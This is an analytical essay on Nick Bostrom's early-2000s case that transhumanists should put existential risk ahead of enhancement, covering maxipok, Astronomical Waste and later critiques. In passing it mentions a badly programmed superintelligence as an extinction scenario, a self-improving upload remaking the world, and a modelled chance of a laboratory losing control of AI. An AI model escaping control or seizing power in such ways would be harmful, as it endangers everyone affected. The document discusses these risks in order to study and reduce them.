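# Nick Bostrom's case that transhumanists should put existential risk ahead of human enhancement

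## Transhumanism and Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk

Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to overcome ageing, limited intelligence and other biological constraints. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and a leading member of the movement, argued between 2001 and 2005 that they should give priority to preventing human extinction and other permanent losses of humanity's potential. Almost everything transhumanists hope for lies in the future, and such a disaster would take it away, whereas slower progress would only postpone it. Bostrom developed the argument in *Existential Risks*, a paper he first wrote in 2001 and published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2002.

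### The movement around 2000

Transhumanists wanted human enhancement, meaning technology that would extend healthy life or raise mental, physical or emotional capacities beyond the present human range. Enough enhancement would produce posthumans, beings with vastly greater capacities than present humans. Much of the discussion took place on the Extropian e-mail list. The Extropy Institute, under its president Max More, combined optimism about technology with politics that *The Politics of Transhumanism*, a survey of the movement's factions, labels libertarian. The survey labels the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom co-founded in 1998, liberal democratic. Bostrom expected the association to spend its early years mainly on education. In a message to the Extropian list in August 1998, he added that he wanted risks and downsides to have "a much more prominent place within transhumanism".

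Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought those risks to a much larger public in April 2000 with *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in the magazine *Wired*. Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) pose a danger that nuclear weapons do not, because their products can copy themselves and a small group could make them from knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities. He considered building defensive "shields" but rejected the idea because a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere might attack the biosphere itself. That left what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of "technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the unilateral American decision to abandon biological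 weapons as a precedent, and accepted that enforcement would require inspection on an unprecedented scale. He also warned that pursuing near immortality might raise the risk of extinction.

Extropians mostly answered that relinquishment was a mistake. More (2000), in *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, called it unethical and said that holding back would "shift power into dangerous hands" and amount to complicity with death. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, thought the technologies inevitable, and Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, proposed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. A smaller exchange on the Extropian list in March 2000 is more telling about the movement. M. E. Smith predicted that many subscribers would disagree with Joy because Joy thought people could and should prevent the end of humanity. To a transhumanist, the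 end of humanity could mean either extinction, which would be a disaster, or a change into something its members would think better, which would not.

Bostrom shared Joy's sense of danger and More's hopes for the future. He discussed the subject with Joy, but he was writing for people who already wanted the technologies. He presented a draft in April 2001 at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, a group concerned with preparing for nanotechnology. In May 2001 he announced the paper on the Extropian list, shortly before presenting it again at the Transvision conference in Berlin.

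### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom first sorts ordinary misfortunes by scope, the size of the group at risk, and intensity, how badly each member would suffer. A risk is endurable if people can recover from the harm or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or permanently cripples their ability to live the kind of life they aspire to. Three levels of scope and two of intensity make six boxes, which Bostrom fills with examples.

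| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition settles the ambiguity in the Extropian thread because it concerns intelligent life and its potential, not the survival of *Homo sapiens* in its present form. It also excludes disasters as severe as a world war with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, or a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. Bostrom calls such events horrible but endurable, since humanity as a whole could eventually recover.

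A third property is probability, by which Bostrom means the best subjective estimate people can make at the time. Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the bomb's first test as the first human-made existential risk, because the people who had to decide could not yet rule this out.

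Bostrom divides existential disasters into four classes, whose names draw on T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper rather than a bang. In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. Bostrom thought the most likely cause was the deliberate release of self-replicating nanotechnology. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, perhaps because a world government with advanced surveillance has permanently stopped technological progress. In a shriek, posthumanity is reached but realizes only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. For instance, an "upload", a human mind copied into a computer, might improve itself so quickly that it could remake the world to suit its own tastes. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but slowly evolves until the things people value have almost disappeared. This could happen if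 minds that spend some of their resources on unproductive pleasures keep losing ground to minds that spend everything on competing.

Three of these four definitions refer to posthumanity, and a crunch is the failure to reach it. On Bostrom's definition, it would therefore be an existential disaster if people lived on for another million years, in peace and reasonable comfort, with the bodies and lifespans they have today. He lists a version of this outcome under the name "technological arrest", in which the transition to a posthuman world proves too difficult and never happens, and he concludes that without technology, the chance of avoiding existential disaster would be nil. In *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?*, a short article for the World Economic Forum's annual magazine, Bostrom (2006) still counted a totalitarian world government that bans enhancement among the ways an existential catastrophe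 could occur.

So the paper contains no case against enhancement. It concerns the order of aims, and a transhumanist who accepts it keeps the old goal and changes what to work on first. Permanent relinquishment of everything Joy worried about would probably be a crunch in Bostrom's terms, though Joy asked for something narrower, and whether limits on the most dangerous technologies would add up to a crunch depends on how many of them people gave up and for how long. (Bostrom noticed that even a long delay might count as a disaster if the standard is what is good for people now alive, and left the question unresolved.)

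Bostrom's yardstick makes the argument easier for transhumanists to accept and harder for anyone else. Joy doubted that near immortality was the most desirable utopia, and someone with his values has no obvious reason to put a peaceful million years in the same category as extinction. Bostrom admits that identifying a shriek requires a view of what is desirable, and that his account of bangs assumes being alive is no worse than not existing. He is less explicit about the value judgement behind crunches, which seems to me to be of the same kind and at least as contestable. But much of the argument holds without that judgement, because Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs.

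### Why safety is neglected, and how large the risk is

People usually learn to manage a danger by suffering from it. Car crashes led to safer cars, and epidemics taught societies how to deal with epidemics. After an existential disaster, nobody would be in a position to apply the lesson, so Bostrom concludes that people must foresee such threats and pay to prevent them before any has occurred. He adds that human instincts and institutions developed in response to smaller hazards, so fear is a poor guide to how large existential risks are. Bostrom notes that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of large ones, but he thinks most of the serious risks have no such precedent.

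Existential risk is also neglected for economic reasons. Protection from extinction is a global public good, so everyone benefits from it, including those who contributed nothing. A country that pays to reduce the risk bears the whole cost but receives a small part of the benefit. Most of the rest goes to foreigners and to future generations, who cannot pay. Markets tend to undersupply such goods. Charity may not fill the gap either, because existential risks cause no suffering yet and donors get little of the warm feeling of helping a visible victim. Bostrom remarked that scholars had written more about the life habits of the dung fly than about existential risks.

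Bostrom argues that putting the probability of such a disaster below 25% "would be misguided" and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He presents this as his subjective opinion, and there is no model behind it. He describes a direct method, which is to assign a probability to each way of failing and subtract the total from one, but he only ranks the scenarios in rough order without giving them numbers. He also discusses indirect evidence, such as the absence of any sign of alien civilizations, which might mean that technological societies tend to destroy themselves. He does not explain how these considerations yield 25%, or over what period the figure applies. The figure covers crunches, shrieks and whimpers as well as extinction, so the probability of disaster under a narrower definition should be lower.

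In 2006, Bostrom compared his estimate with two others. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction over five centuries above 30%, and the astronomer Martin Rees had given present civilization no better than even odds of lasting to the end of the century. The three figures measure different things over different periods, so their rough similarity confirms very little. Bostrom granted that all such estimates involve much subjective judgement, and that people who believe the risk is large may be more likely to write books about it. His argument that even a 1% chance would deserve serious attention, given what is at stake, is more persuasive than his estimate.

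### Maxipok

Because the stakes are so large, Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb for people who act out of concern for humankind as a whole. He calls it maxipok, short for "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. Under this rule, one chooses the available action *a* that maximizes P(no existential disaster | *a*).

One hypothetical policy would bring a posthuman future in fifty years with a 20% chance of existential disaster on the way, and another would take a hundred years with a 15% chance. Under maxipok, the slower policy is better, because both futures are okay if they arrive and arriving early doesn't count. The 2002 paper bases this priority of safety over speed on the claim that an existential disaster would be enormously bad. Bostrom put numbers on the loss only in 2003, when he calculated the future lives at stake.

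Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, but the two give very different advice. No action can reduce the chance of extinction to zero (Bostrom's example is a collapse of the vacuum that began in a distant galaxy a billion years ago and could reach Earth at any moment), so the worst outcome of every action is extinction. Under maximin, people should therefore do whatever they would enjoy most if the end were near, and Bostrom jokes that everyone should start partying. Maxipok avoids this result because it compares actions by how probable they make disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made a similar point on the Extropian list in spring 2001, complaining that Joy treated a 60% existential risk and a 20% one as identical total disasters, when the whole task was to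 get from 60% to 20%.

Taken strictly, maxipok would justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny gain in safety and leave people indifferent between a mediocre but okay future and a splendid one. Bostrom guards against this reading by calling the rule a *prima facie* suggestion and acknowledging other moral objectives.

### Differential technological development

Maxipok leaves open what anyone should do about a dangerous technology, and Bostrom disagrees with Joy on that question, although he does not name him in this part of the paper. Bostrom argues that governments probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines that can survive in the wild might kill everyone. Commercial potential is less fixed than this argument requires,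 since public hostility can shrink a market, but a worldwide ban without breaches would be difficult to achieve, and Joy conceded much of that difficulty in his remarks on verification.

Bostrom says people can influence how fast technologies arrive and, to some extent, their order. He therefore proposes differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying work on biological weapons. In nanotechnology it means having defences in place before many independent powers can attack. Even a temporary delay is useful under this policy, because it only has to last until the defence is ready.

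Joy had already argued that defences would come too late and be as dangerous as the weapons. Bostrom partly agrees, because he thinks a destructive replicator is considerably easier to build than an effective shield and expects a period of vulnerability after the first is built and before the second is ready. He does not reply to Joy's worry that the shield might get out of control.

Under this policy, Bostrom wants people to pursue a handful of technologies "as vigorously as possible", including intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance. They could make people wiser individually and collectively and help governments enforce regulation. He admits that clever villains would benefit too, but judges the balance favourable. Some enhancement is thus a means of reducing risk, and transhumanists who accept maxipok can consistently work on it. The list omits life extension,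 a central aim of the Extropy Institute.

The other recommendation is to get superintelligence early. By superintelligence Bostrom means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, and he ranks a badly programmed one fourth among his possible bangs. His argument turns on order. Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence ends in disaster and *n* the chance that nanotechnology does. A superintelligence that went well could advise on policy and speed up the design of defences, which would cut *n* to some smaller value *m*. If superintelligence comes first, the chance of surviving both is (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*). If nanotechnology comes first, it is (1 − *s*)(1 − *n*), which is lower, because nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. (The symbols are a reconstruction; Bostrom argues in words, and allows an exception if nanotechnology would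 open a safer route through uploading.)

The comparison works only if *s* is the same in both cases. Bostrom says that humanity must face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. That is true, but the odds of disaster may depend on when it does so. If researchers need time to learn how to give such a system good goals, then hurrying raises *s*, and the advantage of developing superintelligence first could vanish. Bostrom does not account for this in his 2002 argument.

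Bostrom also defends using force as a last resort during the period of vulnerability. He imagines that a leading laboratory has built an assembler, a device that can construct a wide range of objects to atomic precision. Other laboratories are close behind, and designs for deadly replicators are already on the internet. Most countries agree to temporary limits on assemblers, with thorough monitoring, but a few refuse and cannot be persuaded. He argues that the threat to humankind then overrides national sovereignty, and that other states may strike first, using no more force than they need and perhaps compensating the population afterwards. Even temporary limits must hold everywhere while they last, so this proposal faces some of the enforcement problem that he had raised against bans.

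Bostrom had defended preemption on the Extropian list years earlier. When Hal Finney, another subscriber, suggested that the ethical objection to preemptive strikes should carry weight because ethics distils long experience, Bostrom (1997) answered that traditional ethics had developed in circumstances very different from those the first nanotechnological power would create. The 2002 scenario is persuasive largely because Bostrom stipulates that disaster will very probably follow if nobody acts. A government contemplating a real strike would have to estimate that probability, with no more of a model than Bostrom had for his 25% estimate.

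## The 2003 argument that safety outweighs speed

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a short paper in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*, Bostrom argues that utilitarians should care much more about safety than about speed. Stars emit energy that nobody uses, and the longer humanity takes to colonize space, the more of it is lost for good. Bostrom estimates how many lives that energy could support. The first half of the paper reads like a case for developing technology as fast as possible, but he then explains why a utilitarian who accepts the estimate should still give priority to safety.

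### Counting the lives lost to delay

The calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which Bostrom takes to contain about 10¹³ stars. Much more of the universe may be within reach, but the larger the region, the likelier it is that another civilization will have settled part of it first. One estimate in the literature was that a star with a planet-sized computer, built with advanced nanotechnology, could supply 10⁴² operations per second. A human mind needs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer, and simulating its surroundings adds little. The supercluster could therefore run

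10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ human minds

at the same time. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs about 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

Readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer can use a more cautious estimate. If each star supported 10¹⁰ biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and every second of delay would still lose more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) potential lives. On either estimate, a utilitarian who counts all possible lives seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry, because bringing colonization forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity.

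### Why Bostrom reverses the conclusion

Humanity might also never colonize space, and would then lose all the value of doing so. Suppose a spacefaring civilization would last for *T* years, each equally valuable. A delay of *d* years loses a fraction *d*/*T* of the total value, while reducing existential risk by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it. The two balance when *d* = 0.01 × *T*. Galaxies last for billions of years, and even if *T* is only one billion, the break-even delay is 10 million years. This is why Bostrom claims that a reduction of one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years".

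People can realistically cause or prevent delays of only years or decades. The slower of the two hypothetical policies in the previous section took fifty years longer and lowered the risk by five percentage points, a reduction that would justify a delay of at least fifty million years at this exchange rate. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians. He adds that even the slightest effect on the chance of colonization outweighs an effect on its date. This slightly exaggerates, because with *T* at a billion years, a ten-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than one in 100 million.

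Bostrom's enormous population figures do not affect the comparison between speed and safety. Both are measured in the same future lives, so the number of lives per year cancels out, leaving only the ratio of the delay to the length of the future. Safety outweighs speed by the same margin even if a reader rejects simulated minds or divides Bostrom's population by a trillion. The population figures matter when a utilitarian compares either aim with something else, such as relieving poverty now.

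### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on five premises: the total view is correct, the future should be discounted little or not at all, future lives will be worth living, space colonization is feasible, and risk will be low once the dangerous period is over.

The total view counts the welfare of everyone who might ever live, so the absence of possible people is a loss. Bostrom reaches a different result on the person-affecting view, which does not count this as a loss. He thinks the argument for putting safety ahead of speed needs only a weaker commitment than the total view, provided that a significant part of what one values keeps adding up as the population grows. That part could include friendship, beauty or noble character as well as pleasure. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued that the priority of the long-term future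 follows from a much broader set of moral views than total utilitarianism.

Bostrom says that his assessment of the loss could still hold if future goods were discounted somewhat, but the comparison with speed holds only if the discounting is very slight. At a constant discount rate of 1% a year, postponing the whole future by one year reduces its present value by about 1%, so a percentage point of safety is worth roughly one year of delay instead of 10 million. Most utilitarians reject discounting welfare merely because it comes later, but Bostrom notes that they may have to compromise if their actions could affect infinitely many people, a possibility he sets aside.

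Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, meaning one that is easy to accept, because most people think ordinary lives today are worthwhile and an advanced civilization could at least match them. This shows that such a civilization could provide good lives, but not that we should expect it to. If the future contained more misery than happiness, preserving it would not be a benefit.

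Colonization is the most technically speculative premise, but safety could outweigh speed even without it. If civilization stayed on Earth for a million years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 10,000 years, far longer than any now at issue. The premise about later risk matters much more, because if disaster remains likely in every century, civilization will almost certainly not last the billions of years assumed in the calculation.

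### If the risk never falls

The philosopher David Thorstad built an objection on this last premise. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he argued that believing existential risk is high tends to weaken the case for reducing it, and he developed the argument in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts the total view and expected-value reasoning for the sake of argument, so his opponents cannot answer him by defending their ethics.

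In his simplest model, each century of human existence has the same value and the same risk of extinction, and people can affect only the risk in their own century. If the risk is 20%, the expected future is worth four centuries, because humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the present century, and survival is worth that century plus an expected four more. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the expected value to five centuries. The gain is only one century because the 20% risk returns in the next. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point would gain a twentieth of a century, or five years.

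Bostrom expected later centuries to be far more valuable than this one, so assuming constant value is unfair to him. Thorstad therefore also considers the case where value grows. Growth makes reducing risk much more valuable, but a high permanent risk still removes most of the benefit. If settlers spread in all directions at a fixed speed, value might grow with the cube of time. With a 20% risk in every century, cutting this century's risk to 18% would then be worth about 60 times the present century. The same proportional cut would be worth about 75 million times the present century if the risk were 0.2% in every century.

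The usual reply is that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", after which risk will be very low. Bostrom's 2002 paper described one such period of vulnerability. Thorstad accepts that a time of perils would rescue the argument if it were short and later risk were very low. The table gives his values for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, when risk is 20% per century during the perilous period, measured in units of the value of one century.

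| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The argument fails if the perilous period is long, because humanity would probably not survive it whatever people did now. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% daily chance of death for a weekend with someone who faces it for a year. The person facing a weekend should put great effort into surviving it, while the person facing a year would do better to enjoy the time left. Even the most favourable value in the table is modest by Bostrom's standards. Humanity could expect a billion years of safety only if the later risk were about one in ten million per century.

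Risk might fall that far if, as Sagan hoped, wisdom catches up with power. Thorstad finds this idea too vague and doubts that the likely improvements are large enough. For instance, if a country with 5% of the world's population began to act for all of humanity, it would have at most twenty times as many people to protect. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts all natural risks at one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. Colonies light years apart might be safe from engineered dangers too, though they probably won't exist for millennia. Economists have suggested that rising wealth would lead people to spend more on safety.

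Thorstad sets aside the possibility that artificial intelligence might end the dangerous period by putting civilization under the control of a single body able to manage the risks. This is a serious omission in a reply to Bostrom, who had argued in 2002 that a superintelligence could design defences against other technologies. Risk might also fall if most of it comes from inventing new technologies and there is eventually little left to invent. None of these routes is well established, but the argument doesn't depend on certainty. Someone who gave only a 10% chance to the most favourable box in the table would still value the cut in risk at about 16 centuries, and more if later risk were lower. The weakness of this reply is that the case for safety then rests on a scenario that its defender may think unlikely.

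Thorstad's objection weakens the claim that safety outranks every other cause more than the claim that it outranks speed. If civilization can expect only a few more centuries, there will be no time for the vast populations whose delay Bostrom counted as waste, so the utilitarian case for speed weakens along with the case for safety. Helping people who are alive today then becomes a higher priority relative to both.

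### Whether survival is the only lasting thing to improve

Bostrom compares safety with speed, but other changes could last as long as extinction does. In the philosophy dissertation *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) concluded that the general trajectory along which humanity's descendants develop matters most. Preventing extinction is one way to improve that trajectory. Another might be to influence values or political institutions before they become hard to change. Even if extinction would be the larger loss, it may not be the better problem to work on, since the smaller problem may be easier to solve or have fewer people working on it.

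MacAskill (2025) has since quantified the objection in *Better Futures*. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a surviving civilization would achieve only 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Eliminating the 20% risk would gain 2% of the best future's value (20% of 10%). Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 100% would gain 72% (80% of 90%), or 36 times as much. Raising it from 10% to just 12.5% would gain as much as eliminating the risk entirely.

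These figures give the sizes of two problems but don't measure what an extra year of work would achieve. MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his position and claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark". People can at least describe what preventing a pandemic involves, but it is much harder to know which institution or moral idea, if adopted now, would make civilization 2.5 percentage points better for millions of years.

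The disagreement is also partly about the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's includes any permanent and drastic loss of potential, so a civilization stuck at 10% of what it could have been might well count as one of his "shrieks". If so, his maxipok rule already covers much of what MacAskill wants to improve. But the rule would then be much less specific, and someone following it could no longer treat preventing extinction as the obvious place to start.

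Smaller permanent losses cannot be treated this way. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought paper, describes a hypothetical world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but permanently lower the value of civilization by 5% through authoritarian control and lost diversity. The expected value is 99% of the original future's value without the government and 95% with it. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because a 5% loss does not count as a disaster.

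Bostrom defends his argument by suggesting that likely futures may fall into two groups, very good and very bad, with little in between. He suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track". If so, getting into the good group is nearly all that matters. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. Different groups might also divide the galaxies among themselves and only some use their share well, so the total value could fall anywhere between the extremes. This seems more plausible, since convergence requires almost everyone with power to end up correct about values and willing to act on them.

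None of this favours speed, because colonizing the supercluster ten years sooner would not improve the colonists' values. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends considering whether to postpone irreversible decisions so that people have longer to think about them.

### Whether faster growth could be safer

The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell question whether speed and safety conflict. In 2020, Aschenbrenner argued that faster growth during a time of perils raises risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. If he is right, a utilitarian who accepted everything in the 2003 paper might still have reason to hurry, because hurrying could make humanity safer.

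The argument in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) is simplest when danger comes from possessing a technology. The yearly risk then depends on the level of technology, so the total risk at each level depends on how long civilization stays there. Suppose a dangerous stage lasts a century at a risk of 0.2% a year. The chance of disaster during that stage is about 18%, but it falls to about 9.5% if faster progress shortens the stage to fifty years. Progress may make next year more dangerous and still reduce the total risk, provided that a safer level lies ahead. If progress stopped, civilization would face the same yearly risk until disaster came. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that a setback returning the world to 1924 would mostly force it to relive the nuclear standoffs of the past century.

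They also give a reason to expect a safer level of technology. As people grow richer, an extra purchase means less to them and staying alive means more, so they give up more consumption for safety. If this effect is strong enough, risk first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Growth brings the safer, richer period sooner. Thorstad examined this economic support for a time of perils in Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model. He objected that it attributed to consumption dangers that come mainly from technology, and that it assumed governments would choose the best policy. The 2024 model makes technology a direct source of risk, but its result about wealth still assumes good policy.

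That assumption is doubtful if, as Bostrom argued in 2002, countries tend to leave protection to one another. In an online discussion titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman raised the related problem that a country that fears conquest by a rival may build dangerous weapons however rich its people are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

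The effect of speed also depends on where the danger comes from. Developing an unknown technology may carry a one-time risk, regardless of how long people then live with it. If each such step has a fixed risk, taking the same steps faster does not change the total risk. Faster progress increases the risk if taking several steps at once makes each more dangerous, and reduces it if precautions can cover many steps together. If these steps are the only danger, stopping altogether is safest because it avoids the later ones. In the abstract of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) stress that some risky technology already exists, and conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

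Their main result concerns speeding up everything equally. They grant that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding or slowing all research. This is Bostrom's policy of differential technological development. How people use a delay matters just as much. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an artificial intelligence laboratory that could first put all its computing power into safety research, then follow its original development path up to a year late while continuing that research with spare capacity. In Gan's scenario, the chance of losing control of the technology falls from 75% at full speed to 8%. These figures rest on a forecasting group's judgements, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. If it helps little, staying under the same risk limit could require years of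 delay, and a pause spent on other things would only prolong exposure to the systems already in use.

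## Risk in transhumanist documents and at the Future of Humanity Institute

While Bostrom was arguing for safety in academic journals, he was also arguing for it in the transhumanist movement's own literature. In two texts from 2003, he told transhumanists that they had to reduce existential risk, but he also urged them to hurry, because people were dying who might have lived to use the technology. The movement treated his concern with risk as one priority among several. He had more influence over the Future of Humanity Institute, although its early work was mainly about enhancement.

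### Safety and speed in the Transhumanist FAQ

Bostrom wrote *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003) for the World Transhumanist Association as an introduction to the movement. Nearly a hundred people contributed to it across its versions, and he described it as an attempt to state a broad consensus. It is therefore better evidence of what active transhumanists were willing to see published in their name than his own papers are. It is still not very strong evidence, because he wrote the final text and the answers on risk closely follow his 2002 paper, including its proposal for differential technological development.

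In the FAQ, Bostrom says that transhumanists recognize a "moral duty" to promote the reduction of existential risk. As in 2002, he reasons that safety is a public good, so self-interest gives people too little reason to contribute to it. This argument applies to everyone, but transhumanists have a further reason that he does not spell out, since they promote several of the technologies he lists among the gravest dangers.

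Bostrom also gives a slightly lower figure for the danger than the 25% in the 2002 paper, writing that putting the probability below 20% "would be unduly optimistic" and that the best estimate may be considerably higher. He does not explain the change, but the two figures may measure different things. The new one is the chance of a disaster before people get the opportunity to become posthuman, so it seems to leave out anything that happens to a posthuman civilization later, such as the slow loss of value he had called a whimper.

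Bostrom's advice is to "minimize net existential risk". The benefits of technology could be so great, he argues, that getting them at all matters more than getting them in the best possible form. This is the principle he calls maxipok, though he doesn't use the name here. He presumably says "net" because a technology like superintelligence creates one danger and may reduce others. He adds that anyone who builds a superintelligence should first have to make a strong case that launching it would be safer than the alternatives.

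A few pages later, Bostrom writes that persons are not disposable and that 150,000 of them die every day. He therefore thinks it "paramount" that people pursue technology in at least some fields "with maximal speed". He counts a one-week delay in life extension and the technologies that make it possible as a million avoidable premature deaths.

That figure is seven times 150,000, so it assumes that the technology would eventually prevent every death. A treatment for ageing would not stop people from dying in accidents and wars, so the true number of deaths caused by delay must be lower, though still very large if the treatment works. Bostrom notes that many people would get access late, but this is not another reason to doubt the figure. If inventing the treatment a week later postpones everyone's access by a week, the number of lives lost is the same however slowly access spreads.

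Safety and speed need not conflict when they concern different technologies. A transhumanist could speed up research on gene therapy and try to slow work on nanotechnological weapons, and the qualification "in at least some fields" allows this. But the qualification doesn't resolve the conflict when the same technology offers both the benefit and the danger. Bostrom expected molecular nanotechnology to eliminate disease and unwanted ageing, and he also thought that a terrorist group could use it to end life on Earth. He doesn't say in the FAQ how many weeks of delay would be worth accepting to reduce the risk by a percentage point. He calculated that trade-off for people already alive only in his 2026 models of the deaths that delay would cause.

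Bostrom's advice to individual readers is a better guide to everyday priorities. To improve their own odds of becoming posthuman, he recommends that they live healthily, sign up for cryonics (the freezing of a dead body in the hope of later revival), save for life-extension treatments, support the development of the technologies and join others in promoting transhumanism. Making the world safer from existential risk appears at the end of the fourth item. That placement is understandable, because one person's work to prevent extinction does very little for that person's own chances, which is the public-good problem again. Elsewhere in the FAQ he calls reducing existential risk "a top priority", but this is still weaker than his advice to utilitarians in the same year, which gave it the first four places.

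### The conditions for a posthuman future

Bostrom set out the movement's aims more systematically in *Transhumanist Values*, an essay he wrote for a 2003 collection, though scholars usually date it to its 2005 reprint. The essay's core value is the opportunity to explore the posthuman realm, the ways of living, thinking and feeling that human biology does not allow. He suggests that people may be unable to imagine some extremely valuable forms of life, just as chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions or philosophy.

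The essay also supports a value judgement that the 2002 paper mostly took for granted, that remaining human for ever would be a terrible loss for people. Bostrom borrows the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. People may therefore already value posthuman life without realizing it. This is a good reason to explore, but it establishes only that there may be something precious to be found, and not that a long and comfortable human future would be as bad as extinction.

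Exploration depends on global security, technological progress and wide access. Security means above all avoiding existential disaster, and Bostrom calls it "the most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement" of the transhumanist project. Technological progress provides the tools, and wide access means that, ideally, everybody should have the opportunity to become posthuman.

Bostrom also uses wide access to argue for speed, since people who die before the technology arrives never get the opportunity to use it. He says it would be wrong to painlessly kill everyone alive and replace them with six billion very similar people. For a similar reason, he argues, transhumanists should want existing people to become posthuman rather than settle for a new population of posthumans. Someone who cared only about total welfare would not object to the replacement itself. The essay thus appeals to a different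 morality from *Astronomical Waste*, which Bostrom addressed to utilitarians.

The reasoning for putting security first is incomplete. Survival is necessary for a posthuman future, but so is technology, and this doesn't determine which of them a transhumanist should spend an extra hour or dollar on. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, as the FAQ's estimate would allow, and, purely for illustration, that survivors have a 95% chance of developing the technology. The chance of a posthuman future is then 76%. An extra percentage point of survival adds 0.95 points to it, and an extra point on the technology adds 0.8. These gains are so similar that the choice depends almost entirely on how much work each takes.

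Bostrom supplies the missing premises elsewhere. In the FAQ, he argues that several independent routes lead to the main technologies, so if one is blocked, people can try another. He thinks it "almost inevitable" that humans will eventually have the option of becoming posthuman if civilization continues to prosper. If so, researchers can add little to the chance of developing the technology, while the chance of survival could rise by 20 percentage points. Patients and companies will also pay for better medicine, whereas hardly anyone pays for protection against extinction, so an additional person probably achieves more by working on safety. Humanity can also recover from a delay in developing the technology, but not from extinction.

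These premises make the argument much stronger, but the last one has an important exception. People who die during a delay do not recover from it, and Bostrom insists in the same essay that new people cannot replace them. Security also cannot be strictly nonnegotiable, because any path to a posthuman future carries some danger. Bostrom asks only that society avoid "unacceptable existential risks", and he does not say how much risk would be acceptable in return for saving lives sooner.

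### How transhumanists responded

In 2004 Max More, whose Extropy Institute had opposed Bill Joy's call for relinquishment, began to develop the Proactionary Principle in response to the precautionary principle. In its usual form, the precautionary principle advises governments to restrict an activity that may cause serious harm even before scientists have established that it does. More starts from the value of the freedom to innovate. He argues that anyone who proposes a restriction should count what people would lose by it as well as the harm it would prevent, and should keep the restriction in proportion to the probability and size of the danger.

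A follower of Bostrom could accept most of this. Extinction is such a large harm that a proportionate response to even a small chance of it might be severe. The disagreement is about what to do when nobody knows how large the chance is. More wants to protect the freedom to experiment, but people can learn from failed experiments only if somebody survives them. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, an essay on the website of Humanity+ (the later name of the World Transhumanist Association), More lists seven principles, including perpetual progress, practical optimism and rational thinking. Avoiding extinction could come under several of them, but it is not one of the seven.

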